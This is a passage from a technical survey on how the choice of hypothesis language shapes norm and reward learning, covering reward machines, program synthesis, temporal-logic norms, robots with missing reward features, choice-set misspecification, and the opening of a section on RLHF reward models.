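The factor 2|*P*| appears because an edge can require each event to be present or absent. The four-state machine above, with two events and one edge between any two states, has 6 possible edges and 24 possible conditions. With 5 states, 2 alternatives and 13 events, there are 24 edges and 624 conditions. The learner can combine these conditions freely, so each extra one doubles the number of combinations.

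### Adding "all" and "any"

Norms about groups require machines with even more states. Suppose the robot must ask every housemate, in any order, before it takes food from a shared cupboard. If the events name individual people, the machine needs a separate state for each set of housemates the robot may have asked so far. It needs 4 states for two housemates, 16 for four and 64 for six, not counting the states for success and failure.

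Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, add two kinds of condition to the language. In their experiments an agent moves around a grid of numbered, coloured checkpoints. "Any yellow" holds when the agent has just reached a yellow checkpoint. "All yellow" holds once the agent has reached every yellow checkpoint since the machine entered its current state. They compared their learner with Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' method, which can only name individual checkpoints, on three tasks. The times are for the final run of ILASP:

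| Task | Named checkpoints only | With "all" and "any" |
|---|---|---|
| Visit all yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, without stepping on lava | 0.6 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Visit any blue checkpoint, then all yellow ones, then number 7, then the goal | no answer within an hour | 12.8 seconds |

The search got faster even though the richer language contains every condition of the poorer one, because the richer language can describe the same task with fewer edges or states. A grid with two checkpoints in each of six colours and a goal has 13 events. Adding "all" and "any" for each colour, plain or negated, raises the number of possible conditions on an edge from 26 to 50. But "any blue" needs one edge where the poorer language needs two. With 5 states and one edge between any two of them, the richer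 language has 12 × 50 = 600 possible conditions, slightly fewer than the 624 above. "All yellow" also removes states. On the third task, the machine with named checkpoints needs two more states and twice as many edges. On the second task, both machines have the same number of states, and the times are almost equal.

So a richer language makes learning easier when it shortens the correct norm. Otherwise, the extra vocabulary can hinder learning, as it did for Cerna and Cropper's NOPI on tasks that didn't need invented predicates.

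The poorer language produces a worse norm even when learning succeeds. In a house with two people, the learner would acquire "ask Ann and Ben before you take". This norm fits every trace from that house, so the designer gets no warning. When Carol moves in, the robot takes food without asking her. A learner whose language can express "all housemates" would include Carol, as long as the labelling function identifies her as a housemate.

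The richer language can still name individuals, so it doesn't force the learner to acquire the general version of a norm. The preference for small machines leads the learner to the general version, but only if the examples contain enough people. In a house where Ann lives alone, "ask Ann", "ask any housemate" and "ask all housemates" are equally short and fit the examples equally well.

Ardon and colleagues tested generalisation by moving the machine for the first task from a grid with two yellow checkpoints to grids with four and six. The machine needed no changes, but the policy needed retraining. Because they had trained a separate policy for each of the machine's states, they could retrain the one for visiting yellow checkpoints and keep the one for walking to the goal. This was much faster than learning everything from scratch. A single policy for the whole machine failed in the new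 grids. The policy also needs a flag for each yellow checkpoint to record whether the agent has visited it. Six checkpoints give 64 combinations of flags, which means the policy still contains much of the complexity that "all" removes from the norm.

The more recent *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the machine and its list of events from a description of the task, rather than learning the machine from traces. A vision model detects the events in images. If the description doesn't mention the owner's consent, the list of events may well omit it.

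### Norms that need counting

A finite machine can count up to a fixed limit. "Take at most three biscuits" needs a state for each number taken so far, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's example of a duty to clean the river within 20 steps needs a countdown of about 20 states. Tracking whether a count is odd or even takes only two states.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot keep a count that has no upper limit. For example, a machine with ten states cannot represent the norm "return as many books as you borrowed". If the robot can borrow anywhere from 0 to 10 books, there are eleven possible counts, so at least two of them, say four and seven, must leave the machine in the same state. If the robot then returns four books, the machine must give the same verdict in both cases, even though in one of them the robot still owes three. A larger machine fails in the same way at larger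 numbers.

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent that moves any distance north must then move the same distance south. The Runtime Monitoring Language can store the distance in a variable, which may require infinitely many states. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a stack, a memory in which the machine can read only the most recent entry. The stack lets a machine require an agent to leave a maze by retracing its path, however long.

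The extra power makes policies harder to learn. If the path has up to ten moves in four directions, the stack can hold any of 1,398,101 sequences, and a policy that sees the whole stack may have to learn what to do for each. Varricchione and colleagues reduce the number of cases by showing the policy only the top few entries. In the maze, one entry is enough because it determines the next move, so the policy has only five cases to distinguish. Other reward machines use counters, and those with two or more can carry out any computation a computer can.

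That power also makes safety harder to verify. A designer can check what every state of a finite machine permits. But no general procedure can decide whether a machine with two counters will ever reach a particular state, such as one that permits taking without asking. A designer who wants to verify a norm completely therefore has a reason to restrict the language to finite machines.

Putting a limit on the count is often a reasonable compromise. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) lets a designer write a norm with a numeric variable, and requires the variable to change in whole steps between fixed bounds so that an equivalent finite machine always exists. If the robot will never borrow more than 100 books, such a machine can express the borrowing norm. Learning the norm without the variable is harder, because a learner that has seen loans of up to three books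 will choose the smallest machine that fits them, and those examples don't show what to do about a fourth.

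## Norms written as programs in a restricted language

A program can express "return as many books as you borrowed" in one line by comparing two counters, which no finite-state machine can do. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, such as a set of examples or a logical formula. In syntax-guided synthesis, which Alur, Bodik and colleagues defined in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2013), the designer also supplies a grammar, and the synthesiser considers only programs that the grammar can generate. The grammar defines a small programming language, called a domain-specific language (DSL). It restricts the norms a learner can consider, as mode declarations do in ILP.

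### One speed limit in two grammars

Suppose the correct norm is that a car may drive at up to 30 km/h when visibility is under 100 metres, and at up to 90 km/h otherwise. One designer supplies a grammar with `if`, and another supplies only a fixed linear formula with two numbers to fill in:

```
Grammar 1:  Limit ::= Number | if visibility < Number then Limit else Limit
Grammar 2:  Limit ::= Number * visibility + Number
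```

Both learners receive four examples, at 40, 80, 120 and 160 metres. The first tries whole-number thresholds in increasing order and returns the first rule that fits, `if visibility < 81 then 30 else 90`. No linear formula fits all four examples, so the second returns the one with the smallest squared error, `0.6 * visibility + 0`.

| Visibility (m) | Correct limit (km/h) | Grammar with `if` | Linear formula |
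|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| 80 | 30 | 30 | 48 |
| 120 | 90 | 90 | 72 |
| 160 | 90 | 90 | 96 |
| 90 (new case) | 30 | 90 | 54 |
| 500 (new case) | 90 | 90 | 300 |

Both learned norms allow too much speed at 90 metres. The first learner needs more examples, because any threshold from 81 to 120 fits the four it has, but more examples would only tilt or shift the second learner's line.

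If the designer can state the requirement as a formula, a common method, counterexample-guided synthesis, finds the missing examples automatically. A verifier checks each proposed program against the formula for every possible input and returns an input on which the program is wrong. If the proposed threshold were 81, the verifier might return 90 metres. The learner would then propose 91, and the process would repeat until the threshold reached 100.

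If a designer can write down the whole norm, there is little left to learn, so the method is more useful when the formula gives only part of it. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a function of two numbers must give the same answer when the numbers are swapped, and the answer must be at least as large as the first number. A synthesiser that can use `if` can return the larger number, but no linear formula meets both conditions.

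A partial specification can also make a poor grammar safer. If the designer requires only that the learned limit never exceed the correct one, Grammar 2 has solutions, such as 30 km/h at every visibility. That norm is too strict in clear weather, but it never allows the car to drive too fast in fog. The specification needs a further requirement, though, because a limit of zero also satisfies it.

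### Proving that no program will do

In *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019) call a problem unrealizable if no program in the grammar meets the specification. Proving unrealizability for Grammar 2 takes three examples. The limit is the same at 40 and 80 metres, so the multiplier must be zero, but then the formula can't give the different limit required at 120 metres.

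Most grammars generate infinitely many programs, so a synthesiser can't show that none of them works by testing them one by one. Hu and colleagues' main example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers *x* and *y*, in a grammar with only *x*, *y*, 0, 1 and addition. Every expression in this grammar is equivalent to *ax* + *by* + *c*. The inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) force *c* = 0, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, but the formula then gives 2 for the input (1,1), where the right answer is 1, so no expression in the grammar computes the function.

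Their tool, NOPE, finds such proofs automatically. It turns the grammar into a program that makes arbitrary choices. Each sequence of choices builds one expression and evaluates it on all the examples at once. An ordinary program analyser then tries to show that no sequence gets every example right. NOPE took half a second on the example above. Hu and colleagues also made 132 unsolvable problems from standard ones, for instance by allowing one `if` fewer than the solution needs. NOPE proved 59 of them unrealizable, in 16 seconds on average, while existing synthesisers ran out of time on all of them. A later tool in *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) proved 70 unrealizable.

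No method can settle every case, because the general problem is undecidable. Some failures also never show up in a finite set of examples. Suppose the correct limit is 0.6 times the visibility, with no upper bound, and the learner has Grammar 1. The learner can fit any finite set of examples by adding an `if` for each one. But every program in the grammar can return only finitely many limits, so none is correct everywhere. The learner would keep producing longer programs without ever reporting a problem.

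The linear learner that minimised its error gave no explicit warning either. Anyone who checks can see its errors of 6 to 18 km/h, but careless labelling could equally have caused them. A proof of unrealizability shows that the search didn't miss a solution, but not whether the grammar or the specification is at fault.

A strict grammar is also better at exposing mistakes in the examples. Suppose someone adds a fifth example and mistakenly enters a limit of 90 km/h at 60 metres. If the grammar allows only one `if`, the problem becomes unrealizable and the designer can look for the cause. With unlimited `if`s, the learner can return this:

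```
if visibility < 41 then 30
else if visibility < 61 then 90
else if visibility < 81 then 30
else 90
```

This norm fits every example but allows 90 km/h when fog limits visibility to between 41 and 60 metres. Capping the number of `if`s would exclude it, but would also exclude norms with several genuine exceptions.

### Whether programs generalise better

Researchers have often argued that learned programs generalize to new situations better than neural networks do. Most of their evidence is about policies, where the program chooses the agent's actions and a separate reward function defines the norm.

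In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that could drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their grammar allowed standard feedback controllers, which correct the car according to how far a sensor reading is from its target, and `if` statements to switch between them. They first trained a neural network to drive, then searched for a program that imitated it. When they allowed the full policy language instead, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish a lap. Banning `if` added only 0.04 seconds to a lap of about a minute on the easier training track, but six seconds on the harder one.

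The programs were slower than the networks on the training tracks. On four new tracks the programs finished and the networks crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs survived because they drove slowly. They retrained the networks with a reward that gave half as much weight to speed:

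| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48, 76% finished |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54, 69% finished |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13, all finished |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46, all finished |

Only 13 of 30 networks on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg learned to complete their training track, and the percentages count only those networks. So the cautious networks could match the programs on new tracks, but training them was unreliable.

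In Karel, a grid world where a robot moves around and handles markers, the difference came from what the agents could observe. The programs' grammar let them test only the cells next to the robot, while some of the earlier networks received the whole grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view as the programs, plus a record of its last action. After training on small grids, the network scored a perfect 1.00 on four of five tasks on a 100 × 100 grid, while the programs had scored 1.00 on only two. Both almost completely failed the fifth task.

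The parking results are harder to interpret. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) learned policies as small state machines, with a grammar for the conditions that switch between states. One such policy gets a car out of a tight space by driving forward until it is close to the car in front, reversing until it is close to the car behind, and repeating. The policies succeeded in every test run on four of six control tasks and had some collisions on the other two. The neural networks used for comparison usually did well in training and badly on the tests.

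Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the run that did best in training. When Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines on the parking task, only two solved all 100 test positions. The state machines averaged a 26% success rate in training and 16% on the tests. The 15 networks averaged 86% and 18%, and none solved every test position. The state machines' success rate fell less in the tighter test spaces, but neither method solved the tests reliably.

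The racing and Karel results suggest that the early papers overstated the grammar's role. In Karel, the useful restriction was on the vocabulary, and a designer can impose that on a network by removing inputs. In the races, the reward was the norm, and it encouraged driving too fast for unfamiliar tracks. The programs did better there partly because they maximised the reward less well. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would also fail on new tracks if the search found ones better optimised for the training tracks. If so, a designer who relies on a weak policy language to limit the effects of a bad reward would lose that protection as the search improved.

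Programs have other advantages that these results don't affect. Verma and colleagues proved that one of their programs would steer smoothly as long as its sensor readings changed slowly, which they couldn't have done for their network with the tools of the time. Inala and colleagues edited a parking policy by hand to make it steer more sharply. But these advantages depend on keeping programs small. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its scheduling programs to a depth of four because deeper ones, though they perform better, are harder to understand.

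### Norms as temporal-logic formulas

A formula can state a norm directly, separately from the policy that obeys it. In *Inferring and Obeying Norms in Temporal Logic* (2018), Kasenberg argues that robots should be able to learn norms by observing other agents as well as from instruction. The norms are written in linear temporal logic, which adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not": X (at the next step), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). "Ask before you take" could be written as `(not take) U ask`. The standard meaning of U requires the second part to happen eventually, so this formula also requires a robot that never takes anything to ask. The designer has to add `or G (not take)` to remove that requirement.

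Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, infer such formulas from behaviour. They define a formula's violation cost as the smallest number of steps you would have to delete from the record for the formula to hold, with later steps counting for less. A good formula has a much lower violation cost for the observed behaviour than for random behaviour. They also favour short formulas, and their experiments allowed only formulas that begin with G.

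In one test, the norm was to stay in a good state, but attempts to reach that state succeeded only 1% of the time. When the learner considered only which states occurred, 18 of 20 searches returned "always false", a norm that nobody can obey. When it also considered the agent's actions, all 20 searches found the correct norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner made a related mistake about the farmer's duty to pay.

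In the other test, a robot followed a norm that said, roughly, to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The language could express the correct formula and the search generated it, but in all 20 searches the learner instead selected the shorter formulas "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean". Kasenberg and Scheutz say that these arguably describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same actions in that environment. That would not hold if someone else might clean the room, because "always eventually clean" would let the robot wait. The three demonstrations were identical, so the learner had no evidence about such cases.

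The logic also has no operators for duty or permission, as Kasenberg (2018) notes in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*. It can express that a robot never enters uninvited, but it can't directly express that an invited robot is allowed to enter.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, reduce the problem of uninformative examples by letting the learner choose which examples to ask about. The learner keeps every formula that fits the examples so far, picks two that classify some sequence of events differently, and asks a person whether that sequence is acceptable. In their example, a delivery robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. The learner asks about two pickups followed by one delivery, and the answer "no" eliminates every formula that allows that sequence. With a simulated teacher,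 the learner identified all 36 test norms, needing fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples.

The learner is guaranteed to find the right norm only if the language contains it, and the experiments assumed that the designer knew the norm's length to within one symbol. The learner reports failure if no formula fits, and a final test on new cases may expose a wrong formula that does fit. If the formula agrees with the person on all *P* randomly drawn cases, its error rate is at most ln(20)/*P* with 95% confidence, or about 3% for 100 cases. Unlike the sample bound for a finite hypothesis space, this bound holds even if the language lacks the correct norm, but both allow errors in rare cases.

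The person can also give hints, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". Roy and Huang compare two ways of using a hint, either to rank formulas so that the learner considers some first or to exclude formulas entirely. Correct hints cut the number of questions by up to 16%. Ranking by a wrong hint never prevented the learner from finding the norm. However, if the learner excludes formulas because of a wrong hint, it can end up with an incorrect formula that fits the examples.

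### When the language is Python

Language models can write policies and reward functions in a general-purpose language. Rajabpour and colleagues tried this on a maze with too few walls for an agent to find its way by following them. They used FunSearch, a system that repeatedly prompts a language model for new programs and keeps those that score well. After 21 rounds, Qwen 2.5-Coder had written a standard shortest-path algorithm in Python. The algorithm solved mazes of 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 cells, while a neural network with memory averaged about 0.1 out of 1 on both. This was a single run, and the comparison is uneven because the algorithm assumed that the agent could jump between distant cells while searching.

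Python can express any computable rule, so its grammar excludes almost no norm that a designer might want, but it also doesn't stop the learner from acquiring unwanted ones. Some Python program fits any finite set of examples without contradictions, if only by listing them, so the learner will never find its language too small to fit the examples.

The program's inputs still restrict which norms it can express. A Python function that receives only the car's speed and the time of day cannot apply a limit that depends on visibility. But removing a variable is a weaker safeguard than it was in a small grammar, because the model can write code that estimates the variable from other inputs, such as visibility from a camera image. This would help if the designer had forgotten to supply visibility, but it would also let a program infer a person's ethnicity from a photograph or an address when the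 designer had deliberately withheld it.

The scoring also limits which norms the learner will accept. FunSearch kept programs according to how well the agent performed in the maze, so a norm that did not affect that score would be kept only by chance. The language model has a preference bias too, because it is more likely to write some programs than others. Unlike a rule such as "prefer the shortest", this bias is not stated anywhere, so a designer would have to study many of the model's programs to identify it.

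A designer can recover some control by running the code with a fixed list of inputs and functions and rejecting any program that uses others. This restricted Python is in effect a domain-specific language, and it carries the same risk of excluding the right norm.

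## Robots whose reward function lacks the feature a person cares about

Robots that learn from people's corrections can lack an input that the right norm depends on, as the speed-limit program lacked visibility. Their designers usually choose a list of features, which are numbers measured from the robot's path, such as its height above a table. The reward function is a weighted sum of these features, and the robot learns only the weights.

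This hypothesis language is still common. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, uses linear rewards and assumes that someone has supplied a list of candidate features. A short list has a practical advantage, because a robot that must adjust its behaviour after one or two pushes can't estimate many weights. Researchers often work with a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

$$C_\theta(x) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\Phi_i(x)$$

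Here *x* is a path, Φᵢ(*x*) is the total of feature *i* along it, and θᵢ is that feature's weight. The robot takes the path with the lowest cost. When a person pushes the arm, the robot estimates the path that the push is aiming for, *x*_D, compares it with the path it had planned, *x*_R, and updates its weights:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(x_D) - \Phi(x_R)\big)$$

The number α sets the step size. If the push reduces a feature, that feature's weight goes up, so the robot avoids it more in future.

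### A push that changes the wrong weight

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) opens with a person who pushes a robot arm because they want it to stay farther away from them. The robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also changes the arm's distance from the table, which the robot does have a feature for, so it learns to move closer to the table.

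For example, suppose the robot has two features, height above the table and path length, with weights 0 and 1, and α is 0.1. The push lowers the height from 5 to 2 and lengthens the path from 10 to 12. The weight on height becomes 0 − 0.1 × (2 − 5) = 0.3, and the weight on length becomes 1 − 0.1 × (12 − 10) = 0.8.

| Path | Height | Length | Distance from person (not a feature) | Cost before push | Cost after push |
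|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and close (the robot's plan) | 5 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Low and close | 1 | 11 | 2 | 11 | 9.1 |
| High and far (what the person wants) | 5 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 10.3 |
| Low and far (where the push leads) | 2 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 10.2 |

The robot now takes the low path, which is just as close to the person as before. The path the person wanted now has the lowest reward of the four. Another push of the same kind would raise the weight on height again.

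Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this. Suppose the robot starts with three equally probable hypotheses, that the person wants a low path, a high path or a short one. If the push had a probability of 0.8% under the first and 0.1% under each of the others, Bayes' rule would give the first a probability of 80%. All three hypotheses make the push very unlikely, but the 80% doesn't reflect this because the formula divides by the total probability of the push. Bobu and colleagues point out that such methods infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

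### Learning less when the fit is poor

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to estimate β, a parameter in the standard model of human behaviour that designers normally fix in advance. In that model, the probability that a person chooses an action is proportional to e^(−β × cost). If β is zero, the person acts at random, and if it is large, they nearly always choose the best action. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from each push and treat a low value as a sign that the robot's features don't explain what the person did.

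For a push *u*, the estimate is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where *u*\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, and *k* is the number of directions in which the person can push. Say the person pushes with a strength of 4 away from their body and 3 downwards. If they had only wanted a lower arm, pushing straight down with a strength of 3 would have done it. With *k* = 3, the estimate for height is 3/(2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.09. If the sideways part had been only 0.5, the estimate would have been 6. (The real system works with the torques on the arm's seven joints, and makes a separate estimate for each feature because people tend to disturb several at once.)

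The robot then multiplies its update by *p*, the probability that its features explain the push:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi(x_D) - \Phi(x_R)\big)$$

The researchers related β̂ to *p* using recorded pushes for which they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. If *p* is 0.1 in the example, the weights become 0.03 and 0.98, and the robot keeps its original plan.

The recorded pushes came from 12 people, who each corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup along a fixed path. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (*p* = 0.0017). Pushes that corrected a feature the robot lacked still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot with the usual update would have learned something from them.

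In the main study, another 12 people corrected the robot while it learned. On two tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and on the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's reward function included the relevant feature on only one task of each kind. Every participant used both the ordinary update and the cautious one, without knowing how either worked. The study measured regret, the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the ideal path.

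| | Feature missing | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | lower with the cautious update (*p* = 0.001) | no significant difference (*p* = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights | less with the cautious update (*p* = 0.0025) | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious update, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. One would expect this from a method that only prevents mistakes. The study had only 12 participants, ten of them with technical backgrounds, and the researchers told everyone which path to aim for.

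### When a known feature stands in for the missing one

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the robot's arm from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

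| What participants tried to do | Feature present? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | The right weights with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | no | Low confidence in all the weights |
| Keep it away from their body, from another starting position | no | From some demonstrations, high confidence that it should avoid the laptop |
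| Keep the cup close to the table | yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The third row is the most worrying. From the new starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the laptop feature could stand in for the missing one, as urgency did for consent in the first section. Those paths fit the laptop feature well, so there was no sign that a feature was missing. The other demonstrations passed near the laptop, and combining all 12 lowered the robot's confidence, but it still favoured the laptop feature.

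In the last row, the reward function included the right feature, but most people didn't move the cup as the model predicted. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path lowered the cup to the table immediately, whereas most people lowered it gradually. A poor fit may therefore mean that people don't act as the model predicts, rather than that a feature is missing, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell these causes apart. They also warn that misspecification is harder to detect in a richer hypothesis space, as with norms written in Python.

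Even when detection works, the robot doesn't learn what the person wanted. In the numerical example, it avoids the low path but still passes too close to the person. Detection is useful mainly because it lets the robot stop and ask for help.

A method that tolerates wrong answers may not help with a missing feature. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask people to compare pairs of paths, and their method discards the reward functions that disagree with the answers. It allows for a certain share of false answers in each batch, so that a few mistakes don't eliminate the right reward function. But its guarantees assume that the hypothesis space contains this function. If it doesn't, the method could treat a person's consistent concern for an unlisted feature as a series of mistakes.

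### Teaching the robot a new feature

GenEth's ethicist adds a feature when two verdicts contradict each other. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) gives a robot a similar procedure, which starts when β̂ is low. The robot asks the person for feature traces, which are movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person moves the robot's arm away from a position above the laptop several times, in different directions.

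A small neural network then learns a value between 0 and 1 for each position of the arm, which should fall steadily along each trace. Every pair of points on a trace is a training example, so a few traces provide a lot of data. The robot adds the network's output to its list of features with a weight of 0 and returns to the push that it couldn't explain. It updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which should now be the new one.

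In the numerical example, suppose the person has taught the robot to measure distance from people. (The real network would measure closeness, but using distance makes the arithmetic simpler.) The push increased this distance from 2 to 6, so the weight on distance becomes −0.4, while height and length keep their weights of 0 and 1. The high, far path now has a cost of 11 − 2.4 = 8.6 and the original plan has a cost of 10 − 0.8 = 9.2, so the robot takes the high, far path, as the person wanted.

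In tests with an expert teacher on three tasks, this method learned more accurate rewards than a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. Twelve other people taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were less accurate on average than the experts', though not significantly so, and these features still led to better rewards than expert demonstrations did. The researchers had told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify the missing feature themselves. Bobu and colleagues add that a person might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) later extended the method to rewards learned offline.

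The network can only build features from its inputs, which were the positions of the arm and objects and the orientation of the robot's hand. It therefore can't learn to avoid a laptop only when the cup is open, as Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) confirmed in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. They added inputs for the type and condition of each object. They also let the person move the objects while the robot's motion stays the same, because moving the arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's distance from everything else. In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop, and only the laptop mattered. None of the models they tried could learn this from arm movements, but one learned a feature close to the correct one when the person moved the laptop instead. Ngui and colleagues made all the examples themselves, so how well other people would do this is unknown.

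### Features proposed by language models

A language model can propose a missing feature so that the person doesn't have to demonstrate it. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the model receives a person's demonstration and the robot's best attempt, names a feature that would explain the difference, and writes code to measure it. The robot then relearns the feature weights, and the process repeats until its path is close enough to the person's. The paper's system, ALGAE, made this check in simulation by comparing the paths on the true features, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't have.

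ALGAE can only add features. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), can also broaden or remove them. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds distance from the laptop, broadens it to all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The table gives its scores in a simple grid world, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst:

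| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE (only adds) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Start with a long list and only remove | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Rewrite the whole list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A long initial list still needed editing, because a list of specific objects may lack the general concept. In a study, 12 participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding their intent and performing the task.

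However, most people would share the preferences in that study, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX's developers say it breaks down when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. Someone who cares about the laptop but not an old calculator would get a norm that is too broad. FLEX also does not use what a correction implies about weights, so "stay even further away" does not directly change the weight given to distance.

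If a designer left a feature out on purpose, FLEX could add it back, since none of its three operations checks for forbidden features. A filter like the one suggested for ILP rules should be easier to add here than for the neural network in feature expansive reward learning, because each feature has a name and readable code. (The reward models in the next section learn their own internal features, which usually have neither.)

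A robot may also have the right feature but learn the wrong weight for it, because the person paid little attention to that feature while demonstrating. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that vary widely between demonstrations. Their robot tells the person which of these features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations, which can reveal whether the person didn't care about a feature or just wasn't paying attention to it. But the robot can ask only about features it already has.

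### A wrong assumption about the person's options

A robot whose reward function includes every relevant feature can still learn the wrong norm if it is mistaken about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper one. The robot assumes that the shopper compared both and concludes that they like flashy packaging.

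The robot's model gives an option *c* from a choice set *C* the probability

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

where *r*_θ(*c*) is the option's reward under the weights θ. If the shopper noticed only one packet, this probability is 1 whatever they like, so the purchase is no evidence at all. Suppose instead that the robot puts both packets in *C*, sets β to 1, and considers two equally likely shoppers, one who values the flashy packet 2 points more than the other and one who values it 2 points less. The purchase then has a probability of 88% for the first and 12% for the second, and the robot becomes 88% sure of a preference for which it has no evidence.

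Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch in small grid worlds where the robot had to learn how bad lava is. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that has the right choice set:

| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| yes | too small | 0.04 |
| yes | too large | −0.04 |
| yes | partly overlaps the real one | −0.001 |
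| no | too large | 0.228 |
| no | partly overlaps the real one | 2.059 |

Some of these errors cause no loss on average. If the person would choose the same option from either set, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other, then swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain. The expected regret is therefore zero, although a single error can still cause a significant loss.

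The large figure in the last row comes from cases where the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter paths with less lava were available, and inferred that the person wanted long paths and lots of lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes this reversal less likely. That wouldn't help in the peanut example, where the assumed set is already too large.

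In all these simulations the true reward function was in the hypothesis space, so correcting the choice set would let the robot learn from further examples. Correcting the choice set would not help a robot that lacks the relevant feature. But a wrong choice set can make a feature seem to be missing. For example, a seated person who can reach the arm only from the side may have to push it sideways to lower it. The robot estimates β̂ by comparing this push with a straight downward push that the person couldn't have made, so it may dismiss a correction that its features could have explained.

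## Reward models that give each answer one score

The reward models used to train chatbots reduce each answer to a single number, and there are norms that no such number can express, however large the network is. This limit applies even though the models learn their own features instead of relying on a hand-chosen list, and often have billions of adjustable parameters.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of training a chatbot on people's judgments. Annotators read a prompt and two answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices. The chatbot, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

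### From two answers to two scores

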